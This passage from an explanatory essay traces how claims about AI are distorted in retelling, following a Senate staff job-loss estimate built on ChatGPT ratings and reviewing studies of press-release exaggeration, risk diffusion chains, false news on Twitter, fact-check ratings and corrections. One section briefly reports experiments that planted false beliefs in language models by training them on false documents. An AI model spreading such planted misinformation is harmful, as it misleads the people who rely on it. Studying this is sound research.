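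Other writers misdescribed the estimate's method or made it sound more certain. Fore (2025) wrote near the end of the *Fortune* article *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone* that ChatGPT had helped "compile the list of jobs most at risk", although every job-loss figure in the table depended on ChatGPT's ratings. Tech.co's *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade* attributed the estimate to "a new government report". It also listed as a takeaway that 65 percent of teaching assistants "will lose their jobs", a shift from estimate to certainty that Greenberg calls citation transmutation.

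A minority staff report is the work of staff for the party out of power on a committee, not a finding of the Senate or the government. But it is an official document that people can find and cite. A journalist or student who would hesitate to cite a chatbot for a number can accurately cite a Senate report for it. The citation names the publisher but not the method, so later readers have no reason to suspect that the evidence was a chatbot's answer.

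The op-ed became another source that people could cite. *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025), a news listing for social workers on Information for Practice, which New York University hosts, reprinted Sanders's sentence from the news site Common Dreams. By then the estimate had passed from the chatbot to Sanders's staff, Sanders, a news site and a university-hosted site, and nobody had added evidence for it.

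The committee held a hearing on AI on 9 October. MeriTalk (2025), a news site about government technology, covered it and wrote that "a new congressional report" had found as many as 100 million job losses, again without mentioning ChatGPT. The CHRO Association, a trade group for human resources executives, was more careful. Its summary mentioned the ChatGPT-based model and kept the words "tremendous uncertainty", but wrongly called Dario Amodei the chief executive of OpenAI.

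Both parties cited many unnamed people at the hearing. The Republican chair said that "many predict that AI will create even more jobs", according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact*. Sanders answered such optimism by saying that "many people who know more about this" disagree. Listeners could not tell who these people were or whether they had reached their views independently.

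Sanders repeated the number in a later *Guardian* op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He wrote that his report "found" nearly 100 million replaceable jobs, and again did not mention ChatGPT. *'Slow this thing down'*, a news story about one of his public events, reported that he "cited projections" of tens of millions of lost jobs, without saying who made the projections or giving the exact figure.

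### Tasks, jobs and the case for the exercise

The central objection is that automating tasks is different from eliminating jobs. In *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, Pethokoukis (2025) inferred that the staff had assumed a job would lose 60 to 70 percent of its workers if machines could do 60 to 70 percent of its tasks. He admitted that the description of the method was too vague to be sure.

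An invented firm shows what such an assumption leaves out. Ten accountants spend half their time on work that software can take over. The number the firm still needs depends on how much business it has:

workers needed = 10 × share of work left × growth in business

With the same amount of business, the firm needs five accountants. If lower prices bring in 50 percent more business, it needs 7.5, and if business doubles, it needs all ten. Rating the tasks gives only the share of work left.

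Pethokoukis also objected to treating a chatbot's answers as evidence. He then uploaded the report to ChatGPT, asked it whether the method was sound, and presented the harsh reply as agreement with him. By his own standard, ChatGPT's opinion is as weak a basis for his criticism as it is for the estimate.

In *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) pointed out that a small change in method had once moved estimates of job losses from 47 percent to 9 percent. He also complained that the staff had ignored studies in which AI tools helped the weakest workers most.

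Rinehart's comparison with ordinary turnover is less convincing. He calculated that 480 to 720 million job separations would happen over a decade anyway, so 100 million would be at most about a fifth of the total. But many separations are people leaving jobs that somebody else then fills, while the staff's estimate was about jobs that would no longer need a person.

The best defence of the exercise is that a legislature has to prepare for a transition before any data on it exist. The usual alternative is to quote predictions by executives, who rarely publish their methods. The staff disclosed their model, task list and weights, and they included robots, which studies of chatbots alone leave out. Even if the total is far off, the ranking of occupations may help decide where workers will need support first.

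The defenders also answer the argument that new jobs have always replaced old ones. The staff wrote that AI might take the new jobs too. Schor (2025), a sociologist who testified at the hearing, did not use the 97 million figure in her written statement, but cited research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on US jobs since 1947. They found that new kinds of work roughly made up for jobs lost to technology for four decades, but no longer did after 1987. Schor described the future of employment as "a zone of high uncertainty" but argued for preparing for the worst case.

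This defence works for a scenario. A planner can prepare for the loss of 97 million jobs without thinking it likely, just as people insure houses that will probably not burn down. Once Sanders presented the scenario as a report's finding, his readers could no longer tell that it was a scenario.

Opinion in Congress later moved towards the critics on the main point. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), experts told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that AI might mostly change people's tasks rather than cause mass unemployment. Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper were promoting a bill to add questions to federal surveys. At the October hearing, Banks had promised a bill on labour data, so the hearing may have led to better evidence than the report contained.

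### When a chatbot seems to confirm a claim

Language models learn from web pages, where retellings of a popular claim outnumber its original source. A Senate report's claim that AI could eliminate 100 million jobs came from a chatbot. If someone who has read the claim asks a chatbot to check it, and the chatbot cites the report, that person has heard from the same source again.

Experiments show that repetition can mislead models, just as it can mislead a reader who counts each copy of a claim as separate evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* describes a study in which open models switched to false versions of claims much more often as the share of false claims in their training text rose. In another study, models normally preferred institutional sources, but repeating a claim from a source with low credibility could reverse that preference.

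Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents, including some about capital cities. When questioned directly, the models gave the false answers 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. But in a game that required the same facts, they made the wrong choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. So a model may repeat a planted claim without relying on it much in other tasks, and testing it only with direct questions can lead people to overestimate the damage.

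The same study used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models dropped the inflated number of arrests but still produced the claim that police had arrested people for arson. Misleading wording led to this claim even when the training text gave the lower number, 24. Correcting a figure is therefore not enough if the wording around it is misleading.

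AI-generated text can also become a source for more AI-generated text. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) compared outputs with and without this recirculation. With recirculation, complete false claims appeared more often but were endorsed less explicitly. The models hedged the claims or attributed them to someone. A reader who sees "some reports suggest" in a chatbot's answer may still count the answer as another report of the claim.

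This would be hard to prove for the 97 million figure, because AI companies disclose so little about their training data. A user can avoid mistaking repetition for agreement by asking the chatbot for the original document and reading how the number was derived.

### Forecasters who share their sources

False independence also affects forecasts, including the staff's estimate, whose inputs readers can trace. The report supports the estimate with a 2024 study in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which found that AI could eventually affect more than half the tasks in 46 percent of jobs. But the staff had also based their rating scale on that study, so if the study's way of judging tasks is wrong, both numbers are probably wrong. Schor also cited the 46 percent figure at the hearing, so anyone who heard her and read the report encountered the same research three times.

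The report also cites a forecast by Goldman Sachs. Matuschak notes in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?* that the bank's economists, like the staff, took their list of work activities from O*NET. Their results still differed. Goldman's economists estimated that AI could take over about a quarter of current work, whereas 97 million jobs would be 57 percent of the 170 million workers in Rinehart's count.

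The staff made the two forecasts look more alike than they were. They wrote that Goldman had predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". The full phrase in Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* is "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation". The bank added that not all automated work would lead to layoffs, and that AI was more likely to complement most jobs than replace them. Pethokoukis cited the same bank's estimate against the report, so both sides used Goldman's work as evidence.

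GPT-4.1's ratings may partly repeat what people had already published about automation. The Goldman forecast and the first version of the study by Eloundou and colleagues both came out in 2023, and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, was probably trained on text that discussed them.

It can also be unclear whether executives' predictions are independent of each other. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In June Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted the loss of half of *all* white-collar jobs, and the staff wrote that he had "echoed this warning". If Farley was relying on Amodei, the two predictions are close to one piece of evidence, but if he was thinking of his own company's plans, his prediction is further evidence.

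Statistics can show how much shared sources reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasts is about as accurate as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. Adding one forecaster who uses different data can therefore improve the average more than adding dozens who read the same reports.

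Forecasters who read one another can also appear more certain than they should. If three people predict losses of 10, 40 and 70 million jobs, see each other's numbers and move halfway towards the average, their predictions become 25, 40 and 55 million. The average is still 40 million and nobody has learned anything about jobs, but the range has halved. An outsider who judges their knowledge by how closely they agree will be too confident in the forecasts.

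Discussion can still improve forecasts when people exchange reasons and data rather than just numbers. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not just copy one another, since they still disagreed at the end. Organizers can keep these benefits by asking everyone to write down an estimate and its sources before the discussion. They can then see which forecasts rest on the same report before counting them.

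## How much retelling distorts: media studies and experiments

People noticed most of the distortions described so far because something had visibly gone wrong, so those cases can't show how often retelling changes a claim. To measure that, researchers need the original statement, the retelling and a fixed rule for deciding whether the meaning changed. They also have to choose which retellings to check before they know which ones went wrong. Greenberg, for instance, compared citations with the papers they cited, but only for one belief he had picked himself.

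How much distortion a study finds depends partly on whether its rule for counting distortions covers only an article's opening or the whole article. The Associated Press story about METR's estimate left "well specified tasks" out of its opening but included the words further down, so it would count as a distortion only under the first rule.

### Health news and the press releases behind it

The most thorough measurements of this distortion concern health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examines 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. It compares the releases with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories about the same research.

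They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the journal article did, making a stronger causal claim from a correlation, and applying results from animals or cells to people. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the article, whether or not the article was right.

For causal claims they used a seven-step scale, which Patro, Baruah and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media*, explain with sentences about wine and cancer. An invented claim about chatbots and school grades works the same way:

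| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions chatbots and grades but no relationship |
| 2 | Chatbot use does not lower grades |
| 3 | Chatbot use is associated with lower grades |
| 4 | Chatbot use is linked to lower grades |
| 5 | Chatbot use might lower grades |
| 6 | Chatbot use can lower grades |
| 7 | Chatbot use lowers grades |

The coders took the main claim of a release or news story from its headline and first two sentences. They counted the claim as exaggerated if it was on a higher step than the journal article's main claim.

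Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from leading journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the same 20 universities.

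| Releases | Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of news after an exaggerated release | Share of news after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
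| | Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |

In all three studies, when a press release exaggerated a causal claim, about four in five news stories did too. Judging by the counts in the first study, roughly 70 percent of the news stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a release that had already exaggerated. Much of the distortion therefore seems to begin before a journalist is involved. Press officers usually write releases with the scientists, who approve them, so Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists.

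These studies can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some journal articles may be easy to read too strongly, so a press officer and a journalist could each exaggerate the same finding independently. But journalists under time pressure rely heavily on press releases, so copying is the more likely explanation.

The result for advice did not hold in 2014–15, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their coding rule is the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a careful journalist may add that readers still shouldn't eat too much of it. Under the rule, coders count this warning as exaggerated advice because it wasn't in the journal article. The causal scale may also be finer than the distinctions readers make. Bratton and colleagues cite research in which readers did not consistently distinguish between "associated with", "linked to"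 and "might", so some of the exaggerations that coders recorded may not have changed readers' beliefs.

The scale also records when a claim became stronger but not when it became weaker, so these figures can't show whether retelling exaggerates on balance. Wührl, Wright and colleagues recorded changes in both directions and found that results stated with certainty became uncertain about as often as the reverse.

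Exaggeration did little to help the universities get news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57 percent of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The journal releases and the 2014–15 sample showed no clear benefit either. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

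Caveats also pass from press releases to news. Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal releases from 2011 and found that only about one in seven included a caveat, such as a reminder that a population study can't prove cause. When a release did include one, the odds that the news would too were more than nine times higher. Releases with caveats did not get measurably less coverage, though there were few of them. METR therefore followed sensible practice when it put its study's conditions in the title of its main chart.

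Universities may since have become more careful. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after the first study, though other changes in those years could also have contributed.

Patro and colleagues reanalysed the first study's data and found that news outlets also differed, with some exaggerating in more than 60 percent of their stories. Stories about lifestyle and childhood were exaggerated most, and stories about policy least. Yet Sumner and colleagues had found that outlets were broadly similar in how much they added to a press release. Both results could be true if outlets differ mainly in which releases they cover.

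### Passing a risk from person to person

Many people hear news about a risk secondhand. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied this kind of retelling in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using the example of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed triclosan with a second person. The second person talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers transcribed every conversation and tracked 61 pieces of information.

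Most of the content disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only 13 came up in the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Although all the chains started from the same articles, one came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

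Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24 percent of the alarming statements and 11 percent of the reassuring ones were left by the tenth position. But people who considered triclosan dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements, while those who were less worried tended to drop alarming ones.

Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that people alter a message to fit what they already think. That is plausible, but the correlation between opinion and alteration was only 0.25. Participants also reported their opinions in a questionnaire after their conversations, so what they heard and said may have shaped those opinions.

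Listeners moved partway towards the tone of what they heard. On a scale from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous), the paper's simulations use this rule, with an influence factor close to the 0.45 that the experiment suggested:

rating after = rating before + 0.45 × (alarming share of the message − rating before)

The alarming share is the proportion of alarming statements among those that take a side. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message with an alarming share of 0.8 moves to 0.58. But the line fitted to the participants' answers includes a subtraction of 0.14, which would leave this listener at 0.44. The simulations omit this subtraction. The subtraction may reflect a mismatch between the two questionnaires, since the first asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally because nobody knew anything about triclosan beforehand.

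In the simulations, a balanced message becomes alarming when a group of worried people pass it along, and reassuring when the group is unworried. If this holds outside the laboratory, the same article about an AI experiment could frighten one community and reassure another.

### Does dread make it worse?

Psychologists use "dread risk" for dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. Human extinction caused by AI fits that description, while a data centre's water use mostly doesn't. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared a dreaded topic, nuclear energy, with a milder one, food additives. Its 154 participants were split into 14 chains, half on each topic. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced dangers and benefits, then wrote a message to the next person. Each later person read only the previous message before writing their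 own.

Averaged over the chains, 74 percent of the statements about nuclear energy that took a side were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills take this to mean that negativity grows faster when people dread a topic, but their direct test found no significant difference between the two rates of growth. The experiment shows that messages about the dreaded topic were more negative overall, but not whether retelling widens the gap. The participants had also heard about nuclear power long before the study.

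Each chain split in two at the sixth position. In one branch the sixth person received only the previous message, and in the other the sixth person could also read the original articles. Returning to the originals cut the share of distorted statements from 61 to 20 percent. It had no clear effect on the balance between positive and negative statements, although seven chains per topic may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. People who check a source may therefore get the facts right and still pass on the slant of whoever told them about it.

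A later experiment, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, reports that stressed people spread less alarm.

### The odds that a qualifier survives

After the first two positions in the triclosan chains, each piece of information had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each retelling. If a qualifier likewise survives each step with a probability of 0.8, its chance of surviving five steps is:

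0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The invented laboratory's result on 100 programming tasks came with three qualifiers. If each one survives or disappears independently of the others, all three survive five retellings 3.5 percent of the time (0.33³).

A 0.8 chance of surviving each retelling is high for conversation. The typical triclosan chain lost more than half its content at the first retelling. In Jagiello and Hills's experiment, participants wrote their messages and left out 35 to 37 percent of statements at each step. At that rate, a qualifier would survive five steps only 10 to 12 percent of the time.

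Journalists and officials can do better because they can copy a sentence exactly or look up the original. Anthropic's White, for example, restored the conditions on METR's estimate that earlier retellings had loosened. Suppose writers restore a missing qualifier 10 percent of the time at each step and still drop a present one 20 percent of the time. The chance that the qualifier is present after *n* steps is then:

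1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7ⁿ

After five steps this is about 45 percent, and it never falls below a third no matter how long the chain gets, so even occasional checking limits the loss.

### False news on Twitter

The largest study of how claims travel measured how they spread rather than how much retelling distorts them. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 Twitter cascades between 2006 and 2017, each consisting of an original tweet and all the retweets that descended from it. Six fact-checking organizations had judged the stories being shared true, false or mixed.

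People were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after adjusting for the original account's age, number of followers and other features. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false retweet cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results. Because fact-checkers might choose unusual rumours, students independently checked another 13,240 cascades that they had not covered, and the pattern was nearly identical.

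A retweet copies the original tweet exactly, including its qualifiers, so Vosoughi and colleagues measured which claims people pass on, not how much the claims change. Their results also don't settle what happens to a statement that is true but misleading, like the columnist's "80 percent". Distortion and selection can reinforce each other, though. In the health data, Patro and colleagues found that tweets sharing exaggerated stories were on average more popular than tweets sharing accurate ones.

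Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled "deeper", through longer chains of people. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) and found that false stories had longer chains because their cascades were bigger. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, nearly all the differences in shape disappeared.

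Their result leaves the difference in size intact, and a simple model shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose each person who shares a story prompts an average of *R* others to share it, where *R* is less than 1. The average cascade then contains 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) people, which is two people when *R* is 0.5. If a false story is 70 percent more contagious, *R* is 0.85 and the average cascade contains 6.7 people, more than three times as many, even though the story spreads in the same way.

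The reanalysis suggests that a warning on stories that had passed through many hands would catch popular true stories as often as popular false ones. As Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*, a platform could use such a warning if false stories traveled through longer chains than true ones with audiences of the same size.

Measurements of depth are also uncertain. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who got a story from whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) cautions that this inference requires many assumptions and that the potential for error grows with cascade size.

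### What studies of AI news measure

Research on AI news has mostly examined what journalists cover, whom they quote and how hopeful or worried they sound. According to Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, a 2018 study of six mainstream British outlets by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that industry led the debate, rather than academics or politicians. The outlets presented AI as a solution to problems such as cancer, and journalists rarely questioned whether it was.

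That study describes coverage before ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares the six months before the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after. The researchers took about 49,000 sentences about AI from 5,846 articles on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. A program labelled the kind of situation each sentence describes. For example, it labelled "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" as a warning, with artists as the speakers.

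Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage, and sentences about AI mentioned danger more often. By contrast, most earlier studies had found news about AI positive overall.

More talk of danger doesn't necessarily mean more exaggeration. The second period includes March 2023, when Harris, Raskin and Harari published their op-ed. Accurate and inflated reports of their warning would both count as sentences about danger. Ryazanov and colleagues also don't claim that ChatGPT's launch caused the change.

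Coverage outside the English-speaking world can be quite different. Hernandes and Corsi sorted 3,560 Brazilian articles from July 2023 to February 2024 by topic. About 44 percent dealt with the economy, mostly the use of AI at work, 26 percent with society, mainly fake images and elections, and 23 percent with products. Technology companies appeared often, which Hernandes and Corsi see as a sign of corporate influence.

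None of these three studies compares an article with the paper, company post or interview it reports, so none can measure how accurate the coverage is. Tone is a poor guide to accuracy. The agency report on Matt Clifford had an alarming headline that fairly summarized what he said, while Verdict's reassuring statement that he saw a "zero" chance of extinction was false.

Articles that seem independent may repeat the views of the same few people, so a regular reader may meet those views many times. Ryazanov and colleagues describe research on 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the media space given to AI scholars. In another sample, one journalist wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 of the 15,539 articles they first retrieved because they were complete or near duplicates, though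 overlapping search terms produced some of these.

### From health news to AI news

The finding about health news most likely to apply to AI coverage is that reporters tend to repeat an announcement's wording, including its errors and caveats. Journalists who cover AI work under similar time pressure, and Hernandes and Corsi note that shrinking newsrooms often give technical subjects to general reporters. The false claims about failing AI pilots and solved Erdős problems fit this pattern, since both began with the people who announced the results.

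The distortion rates from the health studies shouldn't be applied to AI claims. In those studies, researchers could check a press release against a peer-reviewed journal article. A company's post about a new AI model is often both the first account of the model and an advertisement for it. A newspaper that faithfully copied an inflated post would count as accurate, so researchers would also have to compare the post with the technical report or the test data, where these exist.

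The typical errors also differ. The health scale is designed to detect correlations retold as causes, whereas retellings of AI results more often omit a date, a comparison group or a scoring rule. The scale would not catch the omitted date in Sina's headline about the 19 percent slowdown. METR had run a randomized experiment, so the headline's causal wording was justified for the programmers it tested. Sumner and colleagues excluded experiments from their causal analysis for that reason, and on their scale the headline would be no stronger than the original. To catch such omissions, coders would need to list each result's qualifiers and record whether losing one makes AI look stronger or weaker.

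## What fact-checkers cover and what corrections achieve

On 29 September 2026, the AI page of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact listed 83 rated claims. The site had rated 38 of them False and 37 "Pants on Fire", its harshest label, which together make up 90 percent. Of the other eight, two were Mostly True, four Half True and two Mostly False. These ratings do not necessarily show how often people are wrong about AI.

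The page's stated purpose is to document how people use AI-generated content to deceive others online, which explains much of that 90 percent. Many of the entries are fakes made with AI rather than claims about AI. In a typical fake, checked by the British organization Full Fact, an AI imitation of Bill Gates predicts a billion deaths from water shortages. The video makes no claim about what AI can do or what it costs. By mid-2025, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checked.

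PolitiFact's checks from 2026 include both kinds:

| Speaker | Claim | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| James Fishback, February | AI data centres raise electricity bills by 30 or 40% and use 500,000 gallons of water a day | Half True |
| Donald Trump, July | The AI industry needs more energy than the whole country produces | Mostly False |
| Byron Donalds, July | A Florida bill ensures that data centres won't raise utility rates | Half True |
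| David Jolly, August | 70 to 80% of Floridians oppose building data centres | Mostly True |
| Sam Altman, September | 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one almond | Mostly False |
| TikTok users, September | Fake videos about a TV presenter and two immigrants | Pants on Fire |
| Sherrod Brown, September | A senator led the push to bring data centres to Ohio | Mostly True |
| Donald Trump, September | The people warning about AI are the same ones who warned about climate change | False |

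Seven of the eight concern AI or data centres, but none of those is about what an AI model can do. Only one of the seven was rated as low as False. The six most recent checks are also the newest on the AI page, and they account for four of its eight ratings above False. Of the page's 77 older entries, 95 percent are rated False or Pants on Fire. The page may be changing as data centres become an election issue, but six checks are too few to be sure.

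Even an archive limited to claims about AI couldn't show what share of all such claims are false, because checkers choose claims that look doubtful and have spread widely. Suppose 1,000 claims about AI are in circulation and 100 of them are false. If checkers examine half of the false claims and 1 percent of the true ones, they publish 59 checks. About 85 percent of those checks find a claim false, although only 10 percent of the claims in circulation are false.

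The share of ratings that are False or worse also depends on how editors categorize claims. PolitiFact listed Fishback's claim and Trump's energy claim under technology, where the share was 55 percent in July 2026. It also listed Trump's claim under energy, where the share was about a third.

### Why claims about AI are hard to rate

Fact-checkers often can't settle a claim because companies hold the data. Putterman (2026), in *Fact-checking Florida governor candidate James Fishback on AI data center water*, found no public data showing that data centres had raised bills by 30 or 40 percent. But Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told her that utilities and state regulators keep data-centre rates from public review. Shaolei Ren, who had made the bottle-of-water estimate, said the share of costs passed on to households was "largely confidential". The lack of public evidence is therefore only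 weak evidence against Fishback's claim.

Total price rises are better evidence. In August 2025, electricity prices in three states with many AI data centres were 12 to 16 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 6.1 percent nationally. Even if data centres had caused the three states' entire increase, it would have been only about half of Fishback's lower figure.

Fact-checkers sometimes have to rely on information from the company whose project is in dispute. In June 2026 activists said a proposed AI data centre in Utah would use more water than the whole state, and a Snopes reporter contacted the developers to check the claim. The developers presumably had the best information, but they also had an interest in the claim being found false.

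Disputed definitions are another obstacle. Trump told the United Nations that the US was leading China in AI "by a lot". According to *PolitiFact fact-checks Trump's UN address on Iran war and AI* (2026), a news digest, PolitiFact considered this partly accurate because the US leads, but only by a few months. Whether a few months is a lot depends on how fast AI improves and what the lead makes possible. Trump also wanted to rename AI "superintelligence". PolitiFact objected that current systems are "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than others. A system can be superhuman at mathematics and still make elementary mistakes elsewhere, so two people may agree on every test result but disagree about whether the system is superintelligent.

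A prediction can't be compared with the facts until its date arrives, so checkers compare it with other predictions. Jacobson (2026), in *Data centers need a lot of energy*, assessed Trump's claim that AI needs more energy than the US produces. Projections for dates between 2028 and 2050 put data centres' share of US electricity demand at 9 to 25 percent. Trump's figure was at least four times the highest projection, so the rating of Mostly False would hold even if the forecasts were far off. A claim that data centres will use 20 percent by 2030 would be much harder to rate. The projections also change, and PolitiFact updated one of them the day after publishing.

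A single label can't show how widely the underlying estimates vary. Altman's almond comparison was rated Mostly False, the same as Trump's energy claim, but the estimates behind Altman's rating ran from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts per almond. Readers can't tell from the label whether he was wrong by a factor of four or 38.

Labels also hide errors that point in different directions. Fishback probably exaggerated the effect on bills, but his 500,000 gallons of water a day is normal for a mid-sized data centre, and the largest can use up to 8 million. Someone who sees only "Half True" can't tell which part is accurate. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy*, which checked a claim about ChatGPT's emissions, explained instead that an exact figure per query was "quite tricky" to calculate. That explanation was more informative than a rating but is harder to fit in a headline.

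People can also mistake what a rating covers. PolitiFact rated Trump's claim about who is behind the AI warnings False partly because some people on the left dismiss the warnings as alarmism, according to *PolitiFact Rates Texas Senate Ad Claim False, Rejects Trump's AI 'Hoax' Comparison* (2026). PolitiFact checked who was worried, not whether the worry was justified. Anyone who remembers the rating as "AI hoax: False" will think PolitiFact found the danger real.

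### Checkers who inherit errors

Fact-checkers depend on secondhand claims too, and one of their explainers may have helped spread the bottle-of-water figure. Masley lists Snopes's *AI's Impact on the Environment, Explained* (16 January 2025) among the pages that repeated it, though he doesn't quote the passage or record any later change to it. A careful check at the time would have traced the figure to a newspaper's methodology note and a paper about a different model. Readers go to Snopes to find out whether a claim is true, so repeating the figure there probably makes it more credible than repeating it on an ordinary news site.

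A fact-checker can use a source that contains an error without repeating the error. Putterman's sources for the Fishback check included a page on data centres and water by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, which Masley lists as repeating the bottle figure. Her article leaves the figure out. She had emailed Ren and used his newer study of public water systems.

### What corrections do to beliefs

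Corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, at least for a while. *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 studies of political misinformation, with 20,963 participants, and found that fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If accuracy is normally distributed, the typical person who read a fact-check was more accurate than about 61 percent of those who didn't.

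The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a rating scale or refuted only part of a claim. PolitiFact's check of Fishback did both. People's existing beliefs and political leanings also weakened the effect.

A false claim can keep affecting people's reasoning after they have seen it corrected, which psychologists call "continued influence". In a well-known experiment reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, even if they remembered the correction. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson.

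The same principle suggests how to correct the story of the drone that killed its operator. Saying only that the Air Force never ran this test leaves people wondering why a colonel described it. Adding that he was describing a thought experiment gives them a true account to replace the false one.

On average, misinformation has little influence on beliefs after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. The correlation between having seen the misinformation and later beliefs had a magnitude of only 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and worse when people had seen the claim several times or the correction was delayed. Ren's statement about the bottle had the advantage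 of coming from the source of the estimate, but it came after the claim had been repeated for 20 months.

Researchers disagree about how soon the benefit fades. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, which reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) found that the gains didn't last in the United States, Great Britain and Canada, even when people saw fact-checks repeatedly, possibly because participants kept hearing false claims about the pandemic between surveys. If so, the bottle figure is closer to the pandemic case, because people still come across it.

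These experiments put the correction in front of every participant in the treatment group, whereas most people who hear a false claim never see its correction. The average effect on an audience is roughly:

average effect = share who see the correction × effect on those who see it

If a tenth of the audience sees a correction as strong as those in Porter and Wood's experiments, average belief falls by about 0.06 points. In the same experiments, seeing the misinformation once raised false belief by less than 0.07 points. A correction that reaches one person in eight could therefore offset the effect of a single exposure on average belief, though the other seven would be no better informed. A claim that people have been hearing for two years has probably had a larger effect than one exposure in a survey.

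### Community Notes

A correction attached to the false post should reach more of the people who see the claim. On the social network X, users can propose such corrections through Community Notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree in their ratings agree that it is helpful.

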